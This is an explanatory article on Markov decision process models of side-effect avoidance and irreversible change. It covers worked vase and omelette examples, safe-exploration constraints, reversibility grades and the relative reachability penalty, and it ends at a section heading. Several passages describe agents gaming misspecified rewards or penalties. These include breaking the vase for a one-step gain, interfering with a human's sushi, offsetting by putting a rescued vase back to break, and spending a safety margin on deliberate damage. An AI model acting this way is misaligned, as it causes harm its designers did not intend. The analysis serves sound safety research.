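# Markov decision process models of agents that pursue a reward while avoiding irreversible change

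## Markov decision processes, irreversible change and a five-state example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment. What happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step, and solving an MDP means finding the way of acting that collects the most reward over time. MDPs are the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error.

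The designer of such an agent has to specify its reward, but nobody manages to include everything they care about. The agent may destroy what the reward leaves out, and some of that damage is permanent. Researchers have tried changing the decision problem to constrain where the agent may go, penalize it for closing off options, or give it extra reward for keeping options open. All these methods face the difficulty of preventing needless damage while still allowing the damage that the task requires.

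Two standard examples show the difficulty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over, since going around it takes longer. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking the vase, but the agent can't make an omelette without doing it. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to be penalized for an effect if and only if the effect is unnecessary for the objective, so it should be penalized for breaking the vase but not the eggs.

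### The model

An MDP has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Some papers attach the reward to a state and others to a state and an action together; in the example below it depends on the state alone. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The return of a policy is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by the discount:

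R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

This sum stays finite when γ is below 1, even if the process never ends. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

The optimal value V(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once in s and acting optimally from then on. Each defines the other:

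Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over the next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

In a finite MDP, a policy is optimal from every state exactly when it always picks an action with the highest Q-value. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents this result as the fundamental theorem of MDPs. An optimal agent therefore breaks the vase if breaking it has the highest Q-value, and the only ways to prevent this are to change the Q-values or remove the action.

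Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume in *Conservative Agency* that the agent can always take a no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. The world may still change during a no-op. The no-op is useful as a point of comparison, because it is easier to tell what the agent changed with some idea of what would have happened if it had not acted.

### A room with five states

The smallest version of the vase problem with a detour has five states. The agent starts in A. It can go straight to the goal and break the vase (A to C), or detour through M and reach the goal with the vase intact (A to M to B). The agent can move both ways between A and M, between M and B, and between C and D, but it can't return from C to A. A no-op leaves the agent in its current state, all actions are deterministic, and the discount factor is 0.9.

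| State | Agent and vase | Moves to | Reward, vase task | V, vase task | Reward, omelette task | V, omelette task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | start, whole | M, C | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| M | halfway round, whole | A, B | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| B | goal, whole | M | 1 | 10 | 0 | 7.29 |
| C | goal, broken | D | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| D | start, broken | C | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the vase task the goal pays 1 per step whatever has become of the vase, so B and C pay the same. The short route reaches C after one step and stays there:

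0 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

The detour reaches B after two steps and stays there:

0 + 0 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.81 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1

So the agent breaks the vase and gains 0.9 by reaching the goal one step sooner. A more patient agent would do the same, because for any discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, the short route returns γ/(1 − γ) and the detour returns γ²/(1 − γ), a difference of γ.

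The action value at A is also highest for moving to C, with a Q of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving to M has a Q of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The no-op has the same value as moving to M because Q assumes optimal play afterwards, and an agent that waits and then walks through the vase is delayed by only one step. An agent that always chooses the no-op gets 0.

The omelette task uses the same map, but "broken" now refers to the eggs. Only C gives a reward, because the omelette exists only there. Moving to C again returns 9, but every policy that keeps the eggs whole now returns 0. The physical change is the same in both tasks and equally permanent, but the next best alternative returns 8.1 in the other task and 0 in this one.

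### Specified reward and true reward

The agent in the vase task did nothing wrong according to the reward it received. The problem is that the specified reward, which the designer gives the agent, differs from the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. Suppose the true reward also subtracts c for every step in which the vase is broken. The short route is then truly worth 9(1 − c) and the detour is still worth 8.1, so the detour is better when c exceeds 0.1. For other discount factors γ, the threshold is 1 − γ, so the more future reward counts, the smaller c can be for the detour to be better.

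The specified reward has c = 0. A designer would write the same function whether they forgot the vase or despised it, so the agent cannot tell which is the case. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" over the rest, and that an agent optimising it might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage, which in this example is one step.

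Adding the missing term to the reward works for a side effect that someone has thought of, such as breaking the vase. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every such disruption. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) similarly complain that a designer has to specify what not to do as well as what to do, and that there are far more things not to do.

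A designer could instead wait for mistakes and correct the reward afterwards. Turner and colleagues model this as a repeated game in which the designer supplies a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designer revises it. Going to the wrong place does little harm in this game, but breaking the vase does permanent harm. With c = 0.5, an agent in B can still earn a true return of 10, while an agent in C can earn at most 5, even after the designer corrects the reward.

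### What makes a change irreversible

An irreversible change is a transition after which no policy returns to the earlier state with certainty. The move from A to C is irreversible because the agent can then go to D and back, but can't reach A, M or B. The move from A to M can be undone in one step. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call an environment "ergodic" if some policy can eventually get from any state to any other. Much of the theory of how agents explore assumes ergodicity, but they point out that most physical systems violate this assumption because they break. A single irreversible transition, such as the move from A to C, is enough to make the five-state room non-ergodic.

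The words "with certainty" matter when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent in D could try to glue the vase, and the attempt works half the time and otherwise grinds the pieces to dust. The agent's best chance of getting back to A is then 0.5, so the break still counts as irreversible. If a failed attempt left the pieces as they were, the agent could keep trying and would eventually succeed with probability 1, so the break would be reversible.

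Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, make a similar distinction in a planning model where actions have several possible outcomes but no probabilities. An action is weakly reversible if some path leads back from each of its outcomes. It is strongly reversible if a policy guarantees the return, assuming that endlessly repeated attempts produce every possible outcome. They call an action "irreversible" only if it is not even weakly reversible. If the risky glue is available, breaking the vase is weakly reversible, because a path leads from the pieces back to a whole vase, but it is still irreversible by the stricter definition above.

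They also consider the cost of getting back to an earlier state, which a yes-or-no test of reversibility leaves out. Their example is a shopping agent for which most actions cost 1, including removing an item from the cart. To undo an order that has already shipped, the agent must return the item at a cost of 10, then search again and try to refill the cart, for a total of 12 if the attempt succeeds. The item may be unavailable each time the agent tries, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit, even though the agent will eventually get back to its earlier state.

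An agent that pursues only its reward will still avoid some irreversible changes, because they reduce that reward. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, consider an agent that can cross thin ice to its goal in 10 time steps or walk round in 20. Halfway over, it falls through with probability 0.5 and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so an agent that predicts this correctly walks round. This prediction is hard to get right. Chowdhury and colleagues show that under any symmetric measure of distance, the fallen agent is at most one step further from the goal than it was before the fall, because falling in took one step. The measure must be asymmetric to reflect that the agent can fall in with one step but can't get out.

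But falling through the ice stops the agent from reaching its goal, while breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. Perfect prediction would only make the agent more confident in the short route, so the loss of the vase has to be added to the objective separately.

### Penalties and constraints

One common way to bring it in keeps the specified reward and subtracts a charge at every step:

specified reward − λ × penalty

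The penalty weight λ is zero or positive. Krakovna and colleagues use a penalty that measures how far the current state is from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. When λ is too low, the agent still causes damage. When it is too high, the agent does nothing, because the penalty for every useful action exceeds the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest interpreting λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how badly the reward may be misspecified. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on their method and replaces the fixed λ with one that the system calibrates as it runs.

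The alternative is a hard constraint, under which the agent maximises reward only among policies that meet some condition, such as keeping the starting state reachable. In the five-state room, this removes the move from A to C. The agent then gets the desired return of 8.1 in the vase task, but it gets 0 in the omelette task, and would still get 0 if the omelette gave a reward of a million per step. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty for this reason. Breaking things gains the agent 0.9 in the vase task and 9 in the omelette task, so any single penalty between those figures protects the vase and still lets the agent make the omelette. It is much harder to determine whether a penalty defined without reference to vases or eggs will fall in that range.

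A serious argument against penalties is that an agent will accept one if the reward is high enough. For that reason, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) rejects penalties for breaking norms and ranks avoiding violations strictly ahead of reward. The agent first narrows its choice to the actions that violate least, then considers what they earn. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly that a fixed penalty weight in deep learning turns a requirement into a trade-off. They give a problem in which no weight works: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε, but minimising the weighted sum gives π/2, which breaks the limit, for weights below 1, and 0, which is stricter than the limit requires, for weights above 1. No weight gives a solution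 in between. In a test that required a network to drop half its parameters, finding an acceptable weight took seven training runs, while a method that handled the constraint directly needed one.

The cosine example may not carry over to the vase, because it depends on a problem that is not convex, as is normal for neural networks. A finite MDP with a limit on expected cost is easier to solve, since it reduces to a linear program if the agent may randomise between actions. Ramirez and colleagues also confine their argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for softer preferences, so whether it applies here depends on which of these "leave the room as it was" is. Krakovna and colleagues agree that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. With side effects the designer usually does not know, and some permanent changes are the point of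 the task. A general rule therefore has to permit some permanent changes, and how well it does so depends heavily on λ and on the choice of penalty.

Penalizing irreversible change also requires the specified reward to include the permanent changes that the designer wants. In the omelette example, the agent makes the omelette despite the penalty only because the reward includes it. Shah and colleagues tested this requirement with a toy train that stops unless the robot feeds it batteries from a supply that nobody replenishes. When the task reward covered both keeping the train running and standing at a door, the two penalty methods they tried could succeed if the penalty weight was small. When the reward covered only the door, both methods failed because they penalized using up a battery as a side effect.

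## Constraining the agent to policies from which it can return

A hard constraint against irreversible change must specify exactly which policies it allows. Moldovan and Abbeel defined such a constraint for exploring robots. These robots don't yet know their transition probabilities, and most exploration methods send them to the states they have visited least. These methods' guarantees hold only in an ergodic environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other. A helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own, and a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift can't get back up.

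### Ergodicity and δ-safe policies

Moldovan and Abbeel represent the agent's uncertainty as a belief, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. Ergodicity, as defined earlier, must then hold across the whole belief. Textbooks often use the word more strictly. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) repeats a definition from the literature under which an MDP is ergodic only if every fixed deterministic policy has a single recurrent class, meaning one set of states that the agent keeps revisiting forever. Hardly any room with a no-op meets this definition, because an agent that always does nothing stays where it started. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) calls the weaker property that matters here "communicating".

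Since even the weaker property rarely holds for machines that can break, Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose a safety level δ between 0 and 1. The agent leaves a home state s₀ and follows an outbound policy until someone recalls it at a random time T, when it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a single return policy for which

average probability of reaching s₀ from the state at time T ≥ δ

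The average runs over the belief, the outcomes of the outbound trip and the recall time. The chance of a recall is 1 − γ at each step, so it is 0.1 when γ = 0.9. The agent doesn't have to return home unless it is recalled, but it must remain able to return.

### Why simpler definitions fail

Removing states or actions labeled unsafe can't always keep an agent safe, because safety can depend on what the agent does over the whole trip, including how often it visits a state. Moldovan and Abbeel give an MDP in which a safe policy and an unsafe one start with the same action and pass through the same state. The safe policy then alternates between two actions and meets a safety level of 0.8, while the unsafe one repeats a third action and is certain to end in an inescapable state.

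The definition requires one return policy for the agent's whole belief, rather than a separate one for each world the agent considers possible. Suppose two equally likely worlds differ in which of two paths leads back, and the agent can't tell which world it is in. Each world has a way home, but the agent doesn't know which path to take.

Planning with the average of the possible worlds also fails, because it treats a fixed but unknown fact as a new random event on each attempt. Suppose the agent in the five-state room has a tube of glue that either always mends vases or never does, with equal probability, and a failed attempt leaves the pieces as they were. The true chance of ever mending the vase is 0.5. In the average model, however, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 regardless of earlier failures, so an agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability 1.

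### A hard problem and a stricter one that is easier

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether δ-safe policies exist under the full definition is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. Their proof encodes 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three variables. The agent travels from home to an outpost and waits there. To return, it must pass through one state for each clause, chosen from three that represent the clause's variables. It can leave a state only if that state's variable is true. The agent's belief treats every assignment as equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula has a solution.

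The theorem is worded slightly more strongly than this proof supports. In the construction, the agent can stay at home, which is always safe, so a δ-safe policy always exists. The proof shows only that checking whether a particular trip is safe is NP-hard. The hardness comes from the agent's uncertainty about the MDP. In a known MDP, the best chance of return from each state is a value function, which standard methods compute quickly.

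Their way round the problem is to impose a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It uses the average model after all, but adds a correction at each step for how uncertain the agent is about the transition:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))], summing over the next states s′

Here p is the average of P over the belief. The correction is zero for transitions the agent knows and negative for the rest. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the corrected value never exceeds the true one if the true value lies between 0 and 1 in every possible world, as a probability of return does.

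For the glue, σ = −0.5. The corrected chance v of mending the vase by repeated attempts then satisfies

v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v

which gives v = 0. The true chance is 0.5 and the uncorrected average gives 1, so the bound errs on the safe side by a wide margin. In their grid-world experiments, Moldovan and Abbeel found the correction to be twice as large as necessary. Halving it for the glue gives exactly 0.5.

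The resulting algorithm has two steps. It first finds the return policy with the highest corrected chance v(s) of getting home from each state s, which is an ordinary MDP problem. It then finds the exploration policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy

expected sum of γᵗ[(1 − γ)v(sₜ) + γσ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≥ δ

Linear programming can solve this second problem. The agent takes one action, updates its belief with what it observes, and runs both steps again. The best policy under such a constraint often randomises between actions, which made the agent wander inefficiently in tests. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent therefore takes the safest of those actions.

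### Grid worlds and Mars

Their first test used grids in which each square has a height from 1 to 5, hidden until the agent stands next to it. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, so it can get stuck in a pit. In one layout, moving east is safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. The algorithm doubles the estimated risk from 0.2 to 0.4. The agent didn't move east with δ = 1, even though there was much more to discover there, but it did at a lower δ. On random maps of up to 40 by 40 squares, the constrained agent uncovered more of the map than the unconstrained ones, because they kept getting stuck.

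The second test simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps, using real elevation data. Each grid square was 20 metres wide, and the rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measured exploration by how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain, calculated as the reduction in entropy of the height map.

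| Safety level δ | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious rover learned 2.4 times as much as it did, and the one at δ = 0.70 learned 11 times as much. No policy met δ = 1. A constraint of 0.98 on the uncorrected average model did as badly as no constraint, which shows that the glue problem matters in practice. These results come from one stretch of terrain, though, and δ = 0.70 allows up to a 30% chance that the rover can't get back.

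Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, separate the danger of a state from the ability to return from it. Their agent knows where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. It takes noisy measurements of a safety value that must stay above a threshold, and predicts the value elsewhere on the assumption that similar states have similar values. Starting from a set S of states known to be safe, it uses these operators:

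- R_safe(S) contains S and the states that the agent can infer to be above the threshold.
- R_reach(S) contains S and every state one action away from it.
- R_ret(X, S) contains S and every state in X from which one action leads into S. Repeating this operator until nothing changes gives every state that can get back to S by a path inside X.

The agent may add a state to S only if the state is in both R_safe(S) and R_reach(S) and has a path back to S through R_safe(S). S grows in this way until no more states qualify. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never visits an unsafe state and, after finitely many measurements, finds the whole safely reachable region to a chosen accuracy.

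They tested it on a 120 by 70 metre area at the same Martian coordinates. With both the return requirement and the safety threshold, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. Without the return requirement, it soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. With the return requirement but no safety threshold, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action.

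The experiment used less cautious settings than the theorem requires, aiming for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, warn that a fixed risk per step makes a dangerous action certain if the run is long enough. With an independent risk of 2% per step, for example, the chance of getting through 100 steps safely is only 13%. Their algorithm guarantees safety for the entire run with high probability, but the agent needs an initial safe set and must know which actions have similar effects. Researchers have also applied the idea of return to continuous control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) accepts states from which a backup policy can recover with high probability within a set time.

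### The constraint in the five-state room

In the Mars experiments the state was the rover's position, so the constraint protected only the rover. Protecting a vase requires a state that includes the vase, as in the five-state room. From A, the agent can reach M or C in one action, but it can return only from M, so the return operator adds M to the set and leaves out C. On the next round it adds B, and then the set stops growing. The excluded states C and D form what Roderick and colleagues call a "safe island", a region where the agent can move around without danger but has no safe way out.

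The result is the hard constraint from the first section. The agent takes the detour in the vase task, for a return of 8.1, and gets 0 in the omelette task however large the reward for the omelette is. The agent may enter a state only if it can come back from it, so the constraint makes no distinction between a chipped saucer and a burnt-down house.

Requiring δ-safety at δ = 1 gives the same results, but a lower level has a side effect of its own. An agent that breaks the vase on its first move can get home only if the recall comes before that move, which has probability 0.1. At δ = 0.9 it can't do this every time, but it can randomise. If it breaks the vase with probability 1/9 and otherwise takes the detour, its safety level is

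1/9 × 0.1 + 8/9 × 1 = 0.9

and its expected return rises from 8.1 to 8.2. The margin below 1 was there to allow for bad luck, and the agent has spent it on deliberate damage. In the omelette task, the same margin allows an expected return of at most 10(1 − δ), or 1 at this level. Moldovan and Abbeel's rule of taking the safest action in the mixture would prevent the deliberate breakage, and would also bring the omelette's return back to 0.

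### Regaining lost reward instead of a lost state

Dai argues that an irreversible change is harmless if the agent can do just as well afterwards, and that people may even want some irreversible changes, such as mixing cream into coffee. Dai therefore defines recoverability in terms of reward. The optimal gain of a state is the highest long-run average reward per step that the agent can get starting from that state. An MDP is recoverable if the optimal gain is the same in every state.

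Baumann and colleagues illustrate an irrecoverable MDP with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, compared with 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. The working robot can keep earning forever, while the destroyed one has a gain of 0, so no later policy can make up for the loss.

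In the five-state room, the optimal gain under the specified reward is 1 from every state in both tasks. Both tasks are therefore recoverable by Dai's definition, and a rule based on it would permit breaking the vase as well as making the omelette. If the true reward in the vase task subtracts 0.5 for each step in which the vase is broken, the gain is still 1 from A, M and B but only 0.5 from C and D, so breaking the vase counts as irrecoverable. The definition thus separates the two tasks correctly only if the agent has the true reward. Dai was studying agents that don't know their environment and learn about reward by receiving it, so the gap between specified and true reward doesn't arise there.

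Dai also considers constraints like Moldovan and Abbeel's too conservative for training, because they forbid any action that is risky in any environment the agent considers possible. In practice, operators replace worn parts and clear workspaces. Dai models this help as a reset action that returns the system to its initial state for no reward, and judges learning algorithms partly by how rarely they use it. If someone could reset the five-state room by bringing a new vase, the agent could get from any state to any other, and breaking the vase would be costly but reversible.

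### Grading changes by what it takes to undo them

Canonaco and colleagues make this cost explicit by adding a budget k to weak and strong reversibility. A strong budget covers the worst case, while a weak budget covers only the lowest-cost path back from each outcome. In their shopping example, adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1, while placing an order has only a weak budget. They suggest that the agent act alone when an action has a small strong budget and otherwise consider asking a human.

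*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) draws a further distinction. An action is universally reversible if the agent can undo it whichever state it was taken in, and uniformly reversible if the same policy undoes it each time. For example, an agent may be able to undo painting a wall white whether the wall was blue or green. But once the wall is white, no single policy based on the current state can restore the right colour in both cases. Canonaco and colleagues use an earlier, more general result that no single policy is guaranteed to undo an action from every state if the action changes something that its preconditions leave unspecified.

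This ruled out 693 of the 1,871 actions in their benchmarks. Among the remaining 1,178, they found 383 with a finite strong budget and 506 for which return was guaranteed but the policy they found had no upper limit on its cost. All but two of those 506 came from a single benchmark domain, so the split is weak evidence of how common such actions are. They also searched only over the variables in each action's preconditions, and a wider search might find lower-cost ways back. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) extend reversibility from single actions to general action templates, and find that some of the resulting problems are undecidable.

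*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of language-model agents that use software tools into four grades: those that leave the world unchanged, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those it can't repair at all. A sent email is compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas a settled payment is irreversible. If a user changes the instructions midway, no planner can avoid having to compensate for earlier actions that conflict with the new ones. Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of available tools in the first two grades, and claim that a low ratio forces the agent to take some minimum number of actions from the other two grades. This doesn't follow, because an agent may have an irreversible tool and never use it.

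None of these grades distinguishes breaking the vase from breaking the eggs. If a shop sold replacements for both at the same price, undoing either would cost the same, even though only one breakage was a mistake. The grades are also hard to assign. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. When one author reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels. They count a change as exactly restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

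Returning exactly to the starting state can erase work that other people have done in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the original from a saved copy. This erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved it. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added, and left the database exactly as it was before the agent acted. This counts as a complete recovery if the result is compared only with the starting state. A penalty based on the same comparison can give an agent a reason to interfere with changes it didn't cause.

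## Relative reachability, a penalty on lost reachable states

To charge an agent for side effects, a designer has to choose a state to compare the agent's current state with and a way to measure the difference. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a revised version of the paper with the omelette example, treats these as separate choices. The state of comparison is the baseline, and the function that measures the difference is the deviation measure. At step t, the penalty that λ multiplies is

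d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where sₜ₊₁ is the state the agent moves into, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline at that moment and d is the deviation measure. Any baseline can go with any deviation measure, so Krakovna and colleagues could test the combinations and trace each kind of bad behavior to one choice or the other.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Moldovan and Abbeel's constraint in effect uses it, because the constraint depends on whether the agent can return there. This baseline works well as long as only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world called Sushi to show what happens when other things change it too. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after every action, and a human eats the sushi when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent has to reach a goal square, and it can either avoid the sushi or take an equally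 short route through the sushi's square, which knocks the dish off the belt.

Once the human has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains it. A penalty based on the starting state counts this loss against the agent as if the agent had destroyed the sushi, so the agent has a reason to take the human's food away. Taking it away would be interference, which means preventing a change that the agent did not cause and that its task does not require it to stop.

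The inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The human eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

But the inaction baseline can create a bad incentive when the task is to prevent something. In the Vase environment, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can remove this deviation by collecting its reward, then putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Since the agent already has the reward by then, even a tiny λ can make offsetting worthwhile.

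Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it whole. The agent is therefore penalized for each change once, at the step where it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing the change later.

### Reachability and the cost of one vase or a hundred

The deviation measures of Krakovna and colleagues are built on reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

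R(x; y) = the largest E[γᵣᴺ] over all policies

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y. The reachability discount γᵣ is above 0 and at most 1, and it need not equal the discount on the task reward. R is the value function of an agent that gets 1 for reaching y and nothing for anything else, so it has a recursion like that of any other value function:

R(y; y) = 1

R(x; y) = γᵣ × the largest Σ P(z | x, a) R(z; y) over all actions a, for x ≠ y, summing over the next states z

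If γᵣ is below 1 and the environment is deterministic, a state three steps away has reachability γᵣ³, and a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. With γᵣ = 1, time no longer matters, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the discounted version approaches this probability as γᵣ approaches 1.

Without discounting, the recursion can have more than one solution. Setting every reachability to 1 satisfies it, even when a broken vase cannot be mended. The correct values are the smallest non-negative solution, which an algorithm can find by starting at 0 for every pair of different states and applying the recursion repeatedly.

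The simplest deviation measure is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline. Undiscounted unreachability penalizes only changes that the agent may be unable to undo. Discounted unreachability also penalizes reversible changes, with a larger penalty for those that would take longer to undo.

Like the hard constraint, unreachability is flawed because it does not account for the size of the damage. Breaking one vase already incurs the maximum penalty of 1, so breaking a hundred incurs the same penalty.

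The Box environment, from an earlier set of test problems called AI Safety Gridworlds, illustrates this flaw. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can later push it back. Even then, the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Unreachability is therefore 1 for a push in either direction, and the agent has no reason to choose the harmless push.

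### Counting the states that the agent has lost

Relative reachability compares the current state and the baseline by how easily the agent can get from each of them to every state in the environment:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summing over all states y

Here |S| is the number of states. With undiscounted reachability and no randomness, the penalty is the share of all states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach now. In the Box environment, pushing the box into the corner loses every state in which the box is anywhere else, while pushing it to the right loses far fewer.

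Krakovna and colleagues work through a room with two vases and four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four are reachable while both vases are whole. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both whole or the state with only the second broken, so the penalty relative to the start is 2/4 = 0.5. If it then breaks the second vase, only one state remains reachable and the penalty is 0.75.

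The penalty grows with the damage, but more and more slowly. A room with n vases has 2ⁿ states, and an agent that has broken k of the vases can still reach 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them. The penalty relative to the start is then

1 − 2⁻ᵏ

which is 0.5 for one vase and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. Breaking a hundred vases therefore costs only twice as much as breaking one. Suppose the room contains ten eggs and a vase, and the task is to make an omelette with all ten eggs. Breaking the eggs loses all but 1 in 1,024 of the states, so breaking the vase as well adds less than 0.0005 to the penalty. Relative reachability has a milder form of the very flaw that it was meant to fix. With the stepwise baseline, plain unreachability would actually do better in this room, because it charges 1 for every object the agent breaks in a separate step. It fails in the Box environment because a single push does either the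 small damage or the large.

The formula compares states one by one because a total can stay the same even when some states become unreachable. Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, describes how much control an agent's actions give it over its future state. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing a fall in empowerment, but an agent that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase might have as much control as before. Relative reachability would still penalize the loss of the states with sushi, because the maximum with 0 stops newly reachable states from cancelling lost ones.

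Relative reachability is one member of a family that Krakovna and colleagues call value-difference measures:

d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)), summing over sources of value x

In relative reachability, each state x is a source of value, Vₓ is the reachability of x, every weight wₓ is 1/|S|, and f(d) = max(d, 0). Attainable utility preservation, a penalty from Turner and colleagues, uses auxiliary reward functions as the sources of value and sets f(d) = |d|, so it penalizes gains as well as losses.

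### The charge in the five-state room

In the five-state room, an agent in A, M or B can reach all five states, but an agent in C can reach only C and D. Moving from A to C therefore makes three of the five states unreachable, and the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is 3/5 = 0.6. The detour through M keeps all five states reachable, so its penalty is 0.

How much the agent pays in total depends on the baseline. With the starting-state baseline, the comparison is always with A, so the agent pays 0.6λ when it breaks the vase and again at every later step:

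0.6λ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6λ

The inaction baseline gives the same result here, because an agent that does nothing stays in A. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.6λ when it enters C. At the next step the baseline state is C, where the vase is already broken beyond repair, so the agent receives no further penalty.

The useful values of λ follow from the gains of 0.9 for breaking the vase and 9 for breaking the eggs:

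| Baseline | Total charge for entering C | Agent spares the vase if | Agent still makes the omelette if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state or inaction | 6λ | λ is above 0.15 | λ is below 1.5 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.6λ | λ is above 1.5 | λ is below 15 |

Both ranges have the same ratio of upper to lower limit, but they don't overlap. At λ = 1, an agent with the starting-state baseline takes the detour around the vase in one task and makes the omelette in the other, while an agent with the stepwise baseline takes the direct path and breaks the vase.

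Discounted reachability also penalizes the detour. With γᵣ = 0.9 and the starting-state baseline, the penalty is about 0.103λ per step at B, compared with 0.542λ at C. Part of the penalty at B arises because A is two steps away and therefore less reachable, but more than half arises because B is further than A from the two states in which the vase is broken. If the goal gave its reward only once instead of at every step, the agent would collect the reward and walk back to A to escape the penalty, which is a harmless case of offsetting.

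### Catching delayed effects

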